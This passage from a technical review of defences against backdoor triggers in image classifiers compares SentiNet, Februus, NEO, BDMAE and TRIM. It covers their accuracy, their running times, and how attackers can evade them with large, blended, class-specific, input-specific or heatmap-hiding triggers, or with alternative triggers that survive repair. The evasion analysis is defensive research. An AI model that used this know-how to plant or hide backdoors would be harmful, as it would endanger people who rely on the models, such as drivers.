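Several recent comparisons include BDMAE, and its original results on small patches have been confirmed. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues compared it with five other repair methods. Against an ordinary patch, it left an attack success rate of 0.66% on CIFAR-10, 0.30% on German road signs and 1.64% on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, no other method had a lower attack success rate or a higher clean accuracy.

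Averaged over five attacks, BDMAE performed worst of the six methods on all three datasets, with attack success rates of 40.32%, 26.23% and 35.66%. BDMAE searches for a suspicious region, so it is poorly suited to the three attacks that alter the whole picture. One of these, which blends a faint cartoon into CIFAR-10 pictures, still worked 97% of the time. BDMAE is therefore the best or the worst method on CIFAR-10 depending on which attacks the comparison includes. For a carmaker worried about stickers, the patch results are relevant rather than the average.

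BDMAE works less well on models that caption images. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), it reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 99.22% to 26.95% on one dataset of captioned photographs and from 99.61% to 62.50% on another. Part of BDMAE's search relies on changes in the predicted label, and captioning has no fixed set of labels, so the weaker results may come partly from adapting the method to a task it was not built for.

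The comparisons also contradict each other. ZIP is a repair method that blurs or otherwise transforms the picture, then restores it with a diffusion model. Against a patch on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 0.90% in tests by Yu and colleagues, but 81.10% in tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *BDFirewall*. Yu and colleagues used a patch two pixels wide and poisoned 5% of the training pictures, while *BDFirewall* used a patch three pixels wide and poisoned 10%. The classifiers also differed. If such small changes can make a nearly perfect defence nearly useless, a single figure is weak evidence of how well a method works under other conditions.

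Each of these comparisons of repair methods also comes from a paper that proposes a new method, and the new method comes out ahead overall. Researchers know their own method best and have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's. *TrojanZoo* is less open to this objection because it ran many attacks and defences on one platform, and its results for NEO were far below the original ones. Abbasi and colleagues count the lack of standard benchmarks across tasks among the field's main gaps.

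### What the test pictures leave out

Most test pictures are tiny, and those in the Februus retest were 28 to 64 pixels wide. A car's camera records whole streets, which contain many more regions that could cause a false alarm. If each harmless region had a 0.1% chance of behaving like a trigger, independently of the others, a picture with ten such regions would cause a false alarm 1% of the time, and one with a hundred would do so 9.5% of the time.

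Nearly all the triggers are also digital. The researcher pastes the same pixels onto every picture, so the trigger never appears at an angle, in shade or out of focus. Abbasi and colleagues note that real objects such as sunglasses and stickers often work as triggers but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A trigger that fails in many frames is a weaker attack, but it may also score lower in an overlay test, which would make it harder to detect in the frames where it works.

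Even simulated changes of this kind can make BDMAE less effective. Yu and colleagues tested a patch attack that uses physical transformations to make the trigger more robust. Against BDMAE, it succeeded 16.14% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20.54% on the ImageNet subset, many times more often than the ordinary patch. On road signs, the rate was 0.34%.

Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet on one real object, a banana, which they filmed in various positions, alone and next to a printed adversarial patch. The patch fooled the undefended network in all 541 frames that contained it, and SentiNet detected it in 93.7% of them. SentiNet also flagged 9.8% of the 610 frames that showed only the banana, twice the false positive rate of the digital test on the same kind of network. This suggests that digital tests overstate the detector's performance.

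### Averaging over video frames

A car's camera sees the same sign in many frames, so the car need not act on a single one. Chou and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over every ten frames. On their video, this removed every mistake. Every group of clean frames was classified as a banana, and SentiNet rejected every group with the patch.

In theory the gain is enormous. Suppose an alarm requires at least six flagged frames out of ten, and errors in different frames are independent. With a false positive rate of 9.8% per frame, the rate for a group is

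$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.098^k\,0.902^{10-k} \approx 0.00013$$

or 0.013%. The share of attacks missed falls from 6.3% to about 0.02%. If one group in 10,000 contains a trigger, about 43% of the alarms are now real, compared with 0.1% for single frames.

The calculation fails if errors on successive frames are strongly correlated. When any two of $n$ frames have a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, averaging them reduces the random variation only as much as

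$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent frames would. With ten frames and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8 frames. Successive frames usually show the same objects from almost the same angle, so a high correlation is likely.

The banana video gives some evidence against the worst case. SentiNet wrongly flagged about 60 clean frames, but they never formed a majority in any group of ten, so they must have been scattered. However, the video had only about 60 clean groups, all showing the same banana. A street has permanent features, such as an unusual shop sign, that could cause false positives in frame after frame. If one clean scene in fifty contained an object like that, voting could not bring the false positive rate below 2%, however many frames it used. Measuring how often this happens would require footage from many different streets, since more frames of the same street would mostly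 repeat the same errors.

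## Triggers and attackers that defeat the assumptions

Searching a picture for a trigger region makes sense only if the trigger is small and in one piece, decides the prediction, and has the same effect on other pictures. Ordinary regions must also rarely meet all of these conditions. Attackers can break any of these assumptions, but doing so usually has a drawback, such as a trigger that is more conspicuous, is less reliable, or no longer fits on a sticker.

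### Large triggers

SentiNet flags a region if pasting it onto clean pictures changes many labels while noise of the same shape changes few. A large trigger escapes because noise that size also changes many labels by hiding the objects underneath. Chou and colleagues tested this by varying the size and transparency of an adversarial patch. Once the patch covered more than about 35% of the picture, SentiNet could classify it as harmless even though about 90% of the attacks still worked.

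The invented boundary from the SentiNet example, $g(F) = 0.92 - 0.6F^2$, shows why a large trigger can escape detection. If a trigger fools the classifier on 95% of the clean pictures, the boundary is $g(0.95) \approx 0.38$. SentiNet flags the trigger as long as the classifier's average confidence stays clearly above 0.38 when noise replaces the trigger. As the trigger grows, that confidence falls, and eventually the trigger scores like the bus. Chou and colleagues add that a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes a classifier label the image "toaster", so it is unclear what counts as an attack at that size.

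Februus has no such control and fails differently, because a large trigger lowers the classifier's accuracy even when the attack is blocked. Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on German road signs until it covered a quarter of the picture. After the repair, attack success was 1.93% at that size and zero for smaller notes. But accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the picture, and it was down to 80.61% at 25%, when the inpainting network had to fill in a quarter of the picture from the rest.

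By default, TRIM ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture, so it never tests a trigger that forms a single region above that size. Despite its title, *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) compared trigger sizes of only 3×3 and 7×7 pixels on CIFAR-10, and the larger covers 4.8% of the picture. TRIM did better on the larger trigger, cutting a fixed patch's attack success rate to 0.55%, compared with 3.30% for the smaller one, probably because Segment Anything outlines the bigger patch more reliably.

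Doan and colleagues reply that a trigger covering a quarter of the picture is conspicuous and very hard to use in the physical world. The difficulty depends on what image the classifier receives. If it receives a raw camera image and the sign takes up 1% of it, the attacker would need an object 25 times the size of the sign. But if another program first crops the image to the sign, a sticker over a quarter of the sign is enough.

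### Triggers in several pieces

A trigger made of separate pieces breaks the assumption of contiguity, but Februus still reduced the success rate of one from 100% to 0.32% in Doan and colleagues' test on their face network. The classifier labelled 91.42% of the repaired pictures correctly, about as many as for a trigger in one piece. Februus removes every area above a threshold in the heatmap, whether or not the areas touch, and its inpainting network was trained on pictures with several holes.

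TRIM replaces one region at a time, which makes its success against a distributed trigger more surprising. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the trigger's success rate from 88.21% to 2.03%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that removing some of the trigger's pieces can weaken it enough to change the label.

Whether this happens depends on how many pieces the backdoor needs. Suppose the trigger has $n$ pieces and the classifier gives the attacker's label whenever at least $k$ of them are visible. Replacing one piece leaves $n - 1$, so the label changes only if

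$$n - 1 < k$$

which means that the backdoor needs every piece. With four pieces and $k = 4$, TRIM flags all four, because removing any one of them restores the correct label. With $k = 3$, it flags none. The two stickers that each suffice are the case $n = 2$, $k = 1$.

The low attack success rate after TRIM suggests that the tested backdoor usually needed all or nearly all of its pieces. Such a trigger is fragile in a street, where dirt or a branch can hide part of it. The result doesn't show that TRIM would stop a distributed trigger that still works with a piece missing. Methods that hide many parts of the picture at once, such as BDMAE, depend less on the trigger needing nearly every piece.

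### Triggers spread over the whole picture

A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern $v$ into every pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no pixel changes by more than a tenth of the brightness range. A warped trigger bends the picture slightly in a particular way, without adding a pattern. Abbasi and colleagues also describe triggers hidden in chosen frequency bands, which change many pixels by small amounts. In all these cases, no single region determines the label, and covering one region leaves most of the trigger in place.

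A region-based defense should not be able to stop a trigger that fills the whole picture, and earlier results fit this expectation. A cartoon blended into whole CIFAR-10 pictures still worked 97% of the time after BDMAE, and covering one spot barely helped the vision transformers. Yet TRIM, which is also region-based, left blended triggers with an attack success rate of about 6% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

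The likely explanation is that the blended trigger didn't fill the picture. The caption of the paper's main comparison, which includes the blended attack, gives the trigger size as 3×3 pixels. A blended trigger of that size is a small, faint patch in one piece, so TRIM's assumptions hold. The size is less certain for ImageNet-10. A 3×3 trigger covers nine pixels, but the smallest region TRIM keeps in its published settings is 32 pixels, so the triggers on those larger pictures may have been bigger than the caption implies.

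TRIM was less effective against faint triggers than solid ones on four other image datasets. The table shows the attack success rates after the repair. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories.

| Pictures | Fixed patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.34% | 3.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.36% | 10.08% |
| German road signs | 3.14% | 6.45% |
| Caltech-101 | 1.31% | 9.94% |

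One would expect this if Segment Anything sometimes fails to outline a faint patch. None of these figures is good evidence about triggers that cover the whole image.

The carmaker has some protection because its images come from a camera. Abbasi and colleagues note that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile under physical changes and heavy image processing. An attacker can't put a slight warp of the entire picture on a stop sign, so such an attack usually requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. A website that classifies uploaded pictures has no such protection, because the attacker supplies the file. One exception on the road is an attack in the survey that uses reflections, which occur naturally in photographs and can extend across the scene.

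Abbasi and colleagues find that defences against blended and invisible triggers are moving away from purely spatial cues. Newer methods look for unusual energy in certain frequency bands or unusual internal activations, or they rebuild the whole picture. TeCo applies ordinary corruptions to the picture and checks how consistently the label changes, using only the classifier's labels and no clean pictures. These methods cover more kinds of trigger but have weaknesses. For example, an attacker can spread the pattern over different frequencies, and rebuilding the picture can damage harmless content.

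### Triggers that work on only some classes

Some backdoors respond to the trigger only in images from certain source classes. For example, a sticker might make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. This restriction doesn't hinder an attacker who cares only about stop signs, but it leaves little for an overlay test to detect.

Suppose a share $s$ of the clean pictures comes from source classes, where the trigger works at a rate $r$, and it works on the others at a lower rate $q$. Pasting it onto all of them gives

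$$F = s\,r + (1 - s)\,q$$

German road signs have 43 classes. With one source class and test pictures drawn equally from every class except the target, $s$ is 1/42. If $r = 0.98$ and $q = 0$, then $F = 0.02$, which is lower than the 0.03 for the harmless shop sign in the SentiNet example.

SentiNet failed in *Demon in the Variant* even when it had the exact trigger region, because the trigger did not dominate the prediction on pictures from other classes and so looked harmless.

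NEO's remedy, pasting the region only onto pictures of the class predicted after covering, raises $s$ to 1 if that is the source class.

The same idea works less well for STRIP, which blends whole pictures. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, points out that STRIP's design assumes a trigger that works on every class. *Demon in the Variant* favored STRIP in its test by blending suspect pictures only with pictures from the source class. At a true positive rate of 95% on German road signs, STRIP still flagged 54.2% of clean pictures. Blending two pictures destroys some of the source-class features that the backdoor depends on. Pasting a small region leaves them mostly intact, so NEO's version is more likely to work.

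Februus doesn't need the trigger to work on other pictures, but it was also less effective against triggers aimed at only some people. Doan and colleagues built a face network in which the trigger was meant to work on 50 of 170 people. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those people and, unintentionally, on up to 17.7% of pictures of the others. Februus reduced the success rate on the chosen people to 15.24%, compared with almost zero for triggers that worked on everyone. After the repair, the classifier correctly identified the chosen people in 83.61% of their pictures.

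One possible reason is that the backdoor now depends on the face as well as the trigger. The heatmap would then spread over both, and part of the trigger could fall below the removal threshold. Doan and colleagues say they could reduce attack success further by accepting lower accuracy. This would fit the explanation, since a lower threshold removes more of the image.

An overlay test might do better on this network. With $s = 50/170$, $r = 0.98$ and $q$ at its highest value of 0.177, $F$ is 0.41. The invented boundary is at 0.82 there, so a small trigger with a confidence of 0.88 would still be clearly above it. The difficult case for SentiNet is a backdoor with very few source classes.

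### Triggers made for one picture

In an input-specific attack, a program computes a different trigger for every picture, and the trigger for one picture has little effect on another. An overlay test then fails even if the heatmap marks the right region. Abbasi and colleagues report that such triggers also evade STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which both assume that one pattern works on many pictures. Chou and colleagues call this an open problem for SentiNet and suggest that its final step could examine the network's internal activations as well as its labels.

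Covering and inpainting tests should be less affected, because they measure only the region's effect in the image being tested. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on two attacks of this kind.

| Trigger | Pictures | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern generated for each picture | CIFAR-10 | 98.12% | 16.34% | 90.56% | 86.03% |
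| Natural object chosen to suit each picture | ImageNet-10 | 91.61% | 5.13% | 84.17% | 78.73% |

The 16.34% is TRIM's worst result in the paper's comparisons between attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say this is because these patterns rarely match the trigger regions TRIM has stored from earlier pictures and are harder to isolate by replacing regions. The first reason can't explain much, because TRIM runs its ordinary test when a region has no stored match. A missing match should therefore slow detection without making it less accurate.

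The second reason is more convincing, and the natural-object attack supports it. Its triggers also vary between images, yet TRIM removed nearly all of them. Objects have visible outlines that Segment Anything can follow, whereas generated patterns may not. Whether a trigger forms a clear region therefore seems to affect TRIM more than whether it varies between images, although the two attacks used different datasets.

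An attacker using a physical sticker cannot easily use a generated trigger, because the sticker would have to suit an image that the attacker doesn't know beforehand and that changes as the car approaches. An attacker who can alter the image file doesn't have this problem. Choosing a natural object to suit a particular street is more practical for a physical attack, but TRIM handled that version well.

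### Hiding the trigger from the heatmap

SentiNet and Februus work only if the trigger both decides the prediction and shows up in a Grad-CAM heatmap. An attacker who knows how the defence works can try to make a trigger that still decides the prediction but doesn't show up in the heatmap.

Chou and colleagues ran several such tests on SentiNet. They first showed that an attacker who can add noise to the whole picture can produce almost any heatmap. An attacker limited to a small patch has far less control. When the researchers used noise in the top left corner to try to create a bright spot in the bottom right, the heatmap stayed bright near the noise.

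They then computed patches to fool the classifier while staying out of the heatmap, and varied the balance between these aims. For each balance, they tested each of 40 patches on 100 ImageNet pictures, for a total of 4,000 attacked pictures. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the highlighted region was below one half. The better the patches hid, the less often they fooled the classifier. At the best balance, patches both hid and fooled the classifier about 10% of the time, whereas the ordinary patch in the main experiments had fooled it on 85% of pictures.

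The 10% could underestimate the risk because it is an average over patches, and a real attacker would print the best one. It could also overestimate the risk, because SentiNet can still catch a hidden patch. If the heatmap covers 40% of a patch, SentiNet pastes that part onto other pictures, and it may be enough to change their labels.

Chou and colleagues also considered attacks on the step that proposes other classes. A patch could contain an area that suggests a different class, so that subtracting the heatmaps removes part of the patch. They thought such a patch would be very hard to build but did not try it. Keeping the original mask as a candidate, as in the 2020 version, should limit the damage. After inspecting the selective search algorithm, they concluded that an attacker who controls only a small area probably can't make it produce segments of a chosen size and position elsewhere.

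A more serious limitation is that the heatmap tests used a clean ImageNet network. The attacker could change the patch but not the network. Someone who plants a backdoor may control the training, and could make the network produce misleading heatmaps.

Doan and colleagues tested this possibility for Februus. They trained backdoored networks on Belgian road signs with a penalty for strong heatmaps on triggered pictures. A weak penalty had little or no effect on the defence. A strong one interfered with the heatmap, but it also lowered the network's accuracy and the success of the attack. The network's average confidence in its predictions fell below 20%. They saw similar trends when they trained networks to move the heatmap away from the trigger or make it random.

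A carmaker would notice a sign classifier that is less than 20% confident on average, so these attacks would probably fail the first inspection. But the defence's designers made these attempts, and they have less reason than an attacker to keep trying. Doan and colleagues themselves conclude that an attacker can evade the removal step, but with a trade-off. In a later survey, Abbasi and colleagues list triggers designed to attract little attention in heatmaps as one of the general weaknesses of patch detectors.

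Doan and colleagues also added noise to whole triggered pictures at run time. Enough noise made Grad-CAM miss the trigger, but it also stopped the trigger from working. This supports the idea that the heatmap and the backdoor depend on the same features. The earlier tests with visual prompts are evidence against it, since Grad-CAM failed to find some optimized triggers that worked.

NEO and TRIM don't use heatmaps, so a misleading one makes no difference to them.

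### When ordinary things act as triggers

The remaining assumption is that ordinary regions rarely behave like triggers. An attacker can weaken this assumption by choosing an ordinary feature as the trigger, such as glasses, shirt colour or a background object. Abbasi and colleagues call these semantic triggers and warn that simple filtering or patch removal often doesn't stop them, because they resemble natural content.

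This objection is strongest for attributes that don't form a separate region, such as the overall colour of a scene. A defender can paste glasses onto other faces in an overlay test, but can't remove a scene's colour without changing the whole picture. Common triggers are also risky for the attacker. If sunglasses activate the backdoor, people who know nothing about it will set it off, and the classifier's owner may notice the errors.

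An attacker who controls training could also teach the network to assign SentiNet's inert pattern to a class, which would undermine the pattern's use as a control. Chou and colleagues reply that the defender chooses the pattern after receiving the network. That reply is fairly strong, because the attacker would have to prepare the network for patterns the defender hasn't chosen yet.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

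Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that repairing a network so that a known trigger stops working can leave the backdoor in place. They planted four kinds of backdoor in networks that classify small images: a fixed patch, a blended pattern, a warp and an input-specific trigger. They then looked for alternative triggers, which are other patterns that activate the same backdoor.

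To describe the backdoor, they compared the network's internal features for clean and triggered versions of the same pictures. If $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ are the average feature vectors in a late layer, the backdoor direction is

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

Moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along the direction $d$, without changing the pictures themselves, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features. The probability reached nearly 100% after the full distance. The trigger's pixels are therefore only one way to produce the feature shift that makes the classifier choose the target class.

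Abad and colleagues next applied two existing methods for repairing backdoored networks and searched for new patterns that push the features in the backdoor direction.

| Repair method | Original trigger, after repair | Alternative triggers, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

By the usual measure, both repairs succeeded or nearly did, since random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Similarly, retraining the network on pictures with the original trigger and the correct labels disabled that trigger, except in the input-specific attack, but alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues had computed before the retraining often still worked. They suggest that such repairs bring the features of triggered pictures closer to those of clean ones, while the last layer still responds strongly to any shift along $d$.

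They also found that the backdoor can be hard to trigger by accident. When they added noise designed to cause misclassification into any wrong class, the networks rarely predicted the attacker's class. A defender who tries this test and sees no preference for one class can't conclude that the network is clean.

The experiment provides limited evidence about stickers for two reasons. First, the alternative triggers are faint noise over the whole picture, and Abad and colleagues compute each one for one picture and one network. An attacker would need access to the image file and detailed knowledge of the repaired network. Second, noise of this strength can often make a network without a backdoor predict a chosen class, so the success rates don't show how much the backdoor contributed. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that success alone proves little, so they guide the search along the backdoor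 direction.

Abad and colleagues did not test defences that inspect inputs, and argue that these are ineffective by design because an alternative trigger can look completely different from the original. This is true of a filter that searches for a known pattern, but not necessarily of SentiNet, which measures what a region does and ignores its appearance. SentiNet would probably still miss the triggers in this experiment, because they are spread out and each works on only one picture. An alternative trigger that fit on a sticker and worked on most pictures would score as high in an overlay test as the original. Abad and colleagues leave the search for alternative triggers that work across many pictures to future work.

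Region-based defences don't change the network, so it stays vulnerable. A carmaker that discovers the yellow sticker trigger should therefore keep testing every suspicious region for its effect on the classifier's output, because a filter that looks only for yellow stickers would miss other triggers.

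## Computational cost

A defence that inspects individual images at run time must fully analyse each one, because it can't tell beforehand which ones contain a trigger. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to examine a face recognition network, but it had to do so only once. At the 2.5 seconds per image reported for SentiNet, a run-time defence would take 5.2 hours to inspect about 7,500 images. A car's camera taking ten images a second produces that many in twelve and a half minutes, and nearly all of them are clean.

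### Counting the work

The time for one picture is roughly

$$T = t_{\text{propose}} + G\,t_{\text{gradient}} + Q\,t_{\text{classify}} + I\,t_{\text{inpaint}}$$

where $t_{\text{propose}}$ is the time to propose regions, $G$ is the number of gradient passes for heatmaps, $Q$ is the number of extra classifier runs, and $I$ is the number of inpainting runs. Each $t$ after the first is the time for one run.

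The computation in a plain covering test depends only on $Q$. A square cover 32 pixels wide that moves across a 224-pixel picture in steps of 8 has $(224-32)/8 + 1 = 25$ positions in each direction, so it needs $25 \times 25 = 625$ classifier runs. If the defender doesn't know the trigger's size and tries seven widths from 16 to 112 pixels, the total is 3,199 runs. Testing every rectangle with sides of those lengths raises the total to 21,609.

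SentiNet avoids this search by using heatmaps, but its overlay test is expensive. With $R$ candidate regions and $N$ clean pictures, it needs

$$2RN = 2 \times 3 \times 100 = 600$$

classifier runs, because it pastes both the region and the noise onto every clean picture. It also has to classify the segments from selective search. Chou and colleagues make this cheaper by computing the feature maps once for the whole picture and cutting each segment out of them, so only the network's last layers run separately for each segment.

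The table lists the classifier runs for the other methods, counted the same way. The last column multiplies the runs by 0.04 seconds, the time Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured for one ResNet-50 query on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. It excludes the time for gradients, segmentation and inpainting.

| Method | Gradient passes | Extra classifier runs | Inpainting runs | Classifier time, one run after another |
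|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding cover, one size | 0 | 625 | 0 | 25 s |
| NEO, full search | 0 | 400, plus confirmation | 0 | 16 s |
| Evolutionary search | 1 | up to about 44,000 | 0 | 30 min |
| SentiNet | 3 | up to 600, plus segments | 0 | 24 s |
| Februus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 s |
| BDMAE | 0 | 46 | 50 | 1.8 s |
| TRIM, 51 regions | 0 | 52 | 52 | 2.1 s |

The evolutionary search needs the most classifier runs, up to 44,000. It tests 40 new rectangles in each of up to 100 generations, and each rectangle takes 11 runs, one on a picture with the rectangle covered and ten on pictures with it pasted in. The search needs fewer runs if it stops early. STRIP blends the incoming picture with clean ones and needs only one run per blend.

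A graphics processor can classify a batch of pictures in much less time than it would take to classify them one by one. Batching helps less when later runs depend on the results of earlier ones. NEO's 400 positions are independent, and so are SentiNet's pasted pictures. The evolutionary search must finish each generation before starting the next. BDMAE can restore its 25 randomly masked pictures together, but its ten refinement steps must run in sequence because each one changes the scores that the next one uses.

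Chou and colleagues estimate that testing a region on all 100 clean pictures in parallel takes 100 times the memory of an ordinary classification. Many services already fill their processors with batches of incoming pictures, and SentiNet would require them to process hundreds of pictures for each one they receive.

BDMAE limits its computation by searching a coarse grid. A 224×224 picture has 50,176 pixels but only 196 grid cells, and the grid stays the same size for larger pictures because BDMAE shrinks them first. Sun and colleagues argue that searching over pixels becomes unworkable for large pictures or irregular triggers, where covering only part of the trigger may leave the label unchanged. Most of BDMAE's computation goes to the 50 runs of the autoencoder, which Sun and colleagues carried out on A5000 or A6000 workstation cards. A smaller autoencoder, with 12 encoder layers instead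 of 24, saves time but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points on 100 ImageNet classes. Using fewer random masks also saves time. The image score was already stable after two of the five rounds, but the label score benefited from more.

### SentiNet's running time

Reported running times for SentiNet differ widely: 23.3, 7.6 and 2.5 seconds. All three were measured with a VGG-16 network on a Tesla K80, a data-centre GPU.

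The 2018 version of the paper gives 2.25 seconds for selective search, 0.35 for one Grad-CAM heatmap and 2.5 for one run of the network, whatever the batch size. If the steps follow one another, the total is

$$2.5 + 2.25 + 2.5 + 3 \times 0.35 + 6 \times 2.5 = 23.3 \text{ seconds}$$

The first term is the classification of the original picture, the third is the classification of the segments, and the last is the six batches of pasted pictures. The total falls to 7.6 seconds if the network classifies the segments at the same time as the original picture, the three heatmaps run in parallel with each other, and then the six batches do the same.

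The 2020 version gives rounded times of 2 seconds for selective search, 0.4 for Grad-CAM and 2.5 for the network. These add up to 4.9 seconds, but the reported total is a projection of 2.5. Chou and colleagues replace the measured 2.5 seconds for the network with 0.1, the time they expect from a better implementation, and assume that a batch takes no longer than a single picture. The 0.1-second estimate is reasonable, since 2.5 seconds is very slow for classifying one picture, but it is doubtful that a batch of 100 would take no longer than one.

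The relative overhead also depends on the baseline. In 2018, Chou and colleagues described SentiNet as about three times slower than ordinary classification, dividing 7.6 seconds by the network's 2.5 seconds. Compared with a network that takes 0.1 seconds, even the projected total is 25 times slower.

They consider a delay of several seconds acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for driving. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds.

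### Faster segmentation and its risks

Selective search would account for 2 of SentiNet's projected 2.5 seconds once the network takes only 0.1 seconds. A neural network that proposes regions would probably be much faster, since it would run on the graphics processor and selective search doesn't. Chou and colleagues reject this option because it would give the attacker another target. Selective search has no training or gradients, but an attacker could poison a neural network's training data or use its gradients to compute a sticker that disrupts its output.

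TRIM instead relies on Segment Anything, a neural network. An attacker can download the same model and, without breaking into the carmaker's systems, test sticker designs until the model fails to outline one.

A failed segmentation harms TRIM more than SentiNet, because TRIM then has no trigger region to test, while SentiNet can still use the original heatmap mask. Chou and colleagues note that an attack on this step would make detection less accurate without disabling it. Even without subtracting the heatmaps of other classes, SentiNet caught most triggered pictures on the trojaned face network.

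SentiNet could therefore accommodate the running time of a fast neural segmentation more easily than TRIM can. A carmaker could even skip segmentation when time is short and accept more missed triggers.

### How NEO reaches 4.4 milliseconds

Udeshi and colleagues report that NEO takes as little as 4.4 milliseconds per picture on a Tesla P4, a data-centre card. This is an average over a stream of 500 handwritten digits in which the first trigger appeared early. Once NEO has confirmed a trigger, it saves the position and covers only that spot in later pictures. A full search takes longer because it needs 400 classifier runs.

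They ran the test on three networks and varied how far into the stream the first trigger appeared. Dividing their total times by 500 gives these averages per picture:

| Network | First trigger after 10% of the stream | After 50% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4.4 ms | 183 ms | 282 ms |
| Faces | 5.5 s | 12.8 s | 20.0 s |
| Road signs | 13.7 s | 40.6 s | 66.1 s |

The best case for digits is 15,000 times faster than the worst case for road signs. It is also surprisingly fast compared with the other digit tests, where the search took about 0.36 seconds for each picture before the first trigger. At that rate, 50 pictures would take 18 seconds, but the reported total for the whole stream is 2.2 seconds.

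Udeshi and colleagues expect short searches in practice because an attacker who has planted a backdoor will want to use it soon. This seems unlikely for a car, since the attacker may wait for months and most cars may never pass the sticker. NEO searches every picture in full until it confirms a trigger, so it does the most computation in cars that nobody is attacking. The full search took about 80 seconds per road sign in the longer tests.

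Some of this computing time looks avoidable. The published pseudocode recalculates the picture's dominant colour for each of the 400 positions, although the colour never changes. If the program does the same, calculating it once per picture would avoid 399 rounds of clustering. Running the positions in batches would also save time.

In a second experiment, the average overhead was only 29%, with 139 milliseconds per face, 21 per CIFAR-10 picture and about 1 per digit. All 500 pictures contained the trigger, so NEO could find it in the first picture and reuse the position for the other 499. The speed also depends on the trigger staying in the same position from picture to picture, whereas a sticker seen from a moving car changes position.

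### Februus and the 100-millisecond limit

For each image, Februus computes one heatmap, runs inpainting once and classifies the result. On an RTX 2080, an ordinary desktop graphics card, Doan and colleagues measured average times per image of 6.32 milliseconds for CIFAR-10, between 6 and 8 milliseconds for road signs, and 29.86 milliseconds for faces with a 16-layer VGG network. They describe these times as comparable to those of STRIP, which detects triggers but doesn't repair the image.

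The Februus paper describes its method as about 800 times faster than SentiNet. This compares Februus's slowest result with the 23.3 seconds SentiNet takes when its steps run one after another. The factor falls to about 250 against SentiNet's 7.6 seconds with parallel steps, and to 84 against the later projection of 2.5 seconds. Part of the remaining gap comes from hardware, because Februus ran on an RTX 2080, a newer card than the K80 used for SentiNet.

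Most of the real difference comes from the overlay test, which checks whether a suspicious region affects other pictures. Februus skips this test, which avoids 600 classifier runs. Without it, Februus also alters clean pictures, which lowers accuracy somewhat, and it doesn't flag attacks. Its inpainting network must also be trained for each kind of picture, but only once, before the car is on the road.

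Doan and colleagues compare Februus's running times with a latency of about 100 milliseconds, which they say is acceptable for self-driving systems from Google, Uber and Tesla. Februus runs within that limit, but the car must also find the sign in the camera image, classify it and decide what to do in the same 100 milliseconds. They note that sign recognition systems work on small cropped images, 13 to 250 pixels wide, like those in their tests. However, a street scene may contain several signs, and checking five of them one after another at 8 milliseconds each would take 40 milliseconds.

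### The price of inpainting in TRIM

TRIM can use slow, high-quality components or fast ones. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy timed both on an RTX 4090 with ImageNet-10-sized images.

| Step | High quality | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining regions | Segment Anything: 0.53 s, 7.00 GB of memory | MobileSAM: 0.022 s, 0.08 GB |
| Filling a region | Stable Diffusion: 5.87 s, 4.85 GB | Classical inpainting: 0.020 s, no graphics memory |

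They describe the 5.87 seconds as the time for one reconstruction. An ImageNet-10 picture has about 51 regions to test, so inpainting them all would take

$$51 \times 5.87 \approx 300 \text{ seconds}$$

or five minutes. Yet another table in the same paper gives an inpainting time of 7.17 seconds for a picture with 51 regions, which is 0.14 seconds per region. The caption of the timing table offers a possible explanation, since it describes the times as per picture. If 5.87 seconds covers all the regions of a picture, the two figures roughly agree. On either reading, a car at 50 km/h travels at least 80 metres before it gets an answer.

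Even the fast components are too slow for driving, at least on large pictures. MobileSAM takes 0.022 seconds. For each of the 51 regions, computing features then takes 0.02 seconds, filling the region takes 0.02 and classifying the result takes 0.04. Run one after another, these steps take about 4 seconds in total. Processing the regions in batches would shorten this. Small pictures take much less time, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only about four regions, and filling them took about 4 milliseconds in total.

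The fast versions may also protect less well. The attack tests used the large version of Segment Anything, so their success rates can't be assumed to apply to MobileSAM, which might miss a faint trigger that the larger model outlines. Classical inpainting spreads the surrounding colours into the gap and can't redraw a missing part of an object. This may partly explain why Februus did so badly in the retest by Do and colleagues, which used classical inpainting.

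### Reusing earlier verdicts

TRIM saves time by storing a numerical description of every region it tests, along with the result. When a new region closely resembles a stored one, TRIM reuses the stored result and skips the inpainting and the query. The comparison takes about a millisecond.

The share of regions that still need inpainting falls as the store fills up:

| Pictures processed | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 |
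|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 37.12% | 75.78% |
| 500 | 17.23% | 49.98% |
| 1,000 | 10.23% | 27.66% |

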